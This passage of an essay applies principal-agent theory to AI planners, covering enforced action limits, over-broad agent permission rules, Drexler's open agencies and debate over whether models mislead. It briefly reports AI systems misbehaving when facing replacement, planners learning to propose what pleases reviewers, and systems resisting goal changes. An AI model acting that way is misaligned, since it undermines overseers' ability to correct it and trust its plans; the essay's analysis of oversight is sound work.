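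**Limits on actions.** A list of permitted actions limits the harm a hostile or incompetent planner can do, as long as something other than the planner enforces it. In Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment, stating a maximum price in the request nearly eliminated the wealth gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Booking software that rejected any higher price would have stopped that model too.

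The list also must not allow more than it appears to. About half of the active command-line users of Anthropic's agent had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

**Refusing attractive plans.** Suppose a decision-maker would gain 10 from a plan if the planner shares her interests and lose 1,000 if it is working against her. She should refuse if the chance that the planner is working against her is above about 1%, however good the plan looks. This argument assumes only that she can't rule out the bad case by checking. Hu and Lei's argument for refusing good plans at random makes a stronger assumption, that the expert will change what it proposes because of the risk of refusal. Software could easily commit her to refusing at random, but if the planner doesn't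 respond to that risk, she loses good plans for no benefit.

### Separating the planner from the executor

The surgeon has less reason to exaggerate if another hospital will operate. Similarly, an AI planner has less reason to distort its plan if it gains nothing from carrying it out. Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed separating planning from execution in an essay on what he calls *open agencies*. He thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car, but not for building a factory. In an open agency, some AI systems generate a variety of plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in steps, with fixed budgets and deadlines. People guide the choice and revise the plan as results come in.

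He stresses that dividing the labour doesn't require less capable models, since a very capable model could fill any of the roles. But if copies of one model fill all of them, the critics may share the planner's mistakes and preferences. A planner can also have a stake in getting its plan approved, even if it has no stake in the plan's execution. If developers reward it whenever a reviewer accepts its plan, it may learn to propose what looks good to the reviewer, as did the surgeon who recommended the new operation to everyone. The prediction therefore depends on how developers train the planner as well as on who carries out the plan.

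A reader of Drexler's essay *The open agency model* objected that a system made of well-behaved parts can still drift in a bad direction or resist changes to its goals, as corporations sometimes do. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a related separation, between a learned model and the conventional software that turns its output into actions. This separation makes the system easier to govern but can create bottlenecks. Drexler offers arguments rather than measurements, so it is unclear how much less a separate planner would distort.

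### The case that the models mislead

Game theory normally assumes that all players have beliefs and desires of the same general kind. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that this assumption doesn't hold when people deal with AI systems. The experiments with language models somewhat support this view. As advisers, the models mostly revealed a bias that the theory predicted they would obscure. As sellers, they behaved differently depending on how their objective was worded.

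Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, doubt that existing models can settle much about advanced AI. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also warn that results often depend on details of the set-up, as Dessein and Marino's disagreement over vetoes illustrates. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks simple terms in a system's objective could rule out harmful actions, but a designer could not use an agency model to check whether they had overlooked a catastrophic one.

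In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson that we can't count on institutions to punish powerful AI agents. One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post answered that the relevant contract is the AI's own motivation, which it would act on without a court to enforce it. If so, enforcement is less of a problem, but mistakes in the contract are more serious because the AI would act on those too.

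Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the opposite side in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, arguing that the theory needs only private information and diverging goals. AI agents have private information because nobody else sees everything they have read or can easily interpret their internal calculations. As evidence that goals diverge, the paper cites simulations in which models misbehaved when their instructions conflicted with their goals or when they faced replacement. These simulations show that goals can diverge, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work or whether the models respond to incentives as the theory requires.

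Some of the predictions hold even if the planner isn't strategic. An enforced spending limit caps the loss whether the planner is hostile, mistaken or following a badly written instruction. A carefully chosen default or a random refusal improves the proposals only if the planner anticipates it, and developers would have to test whether each system does.
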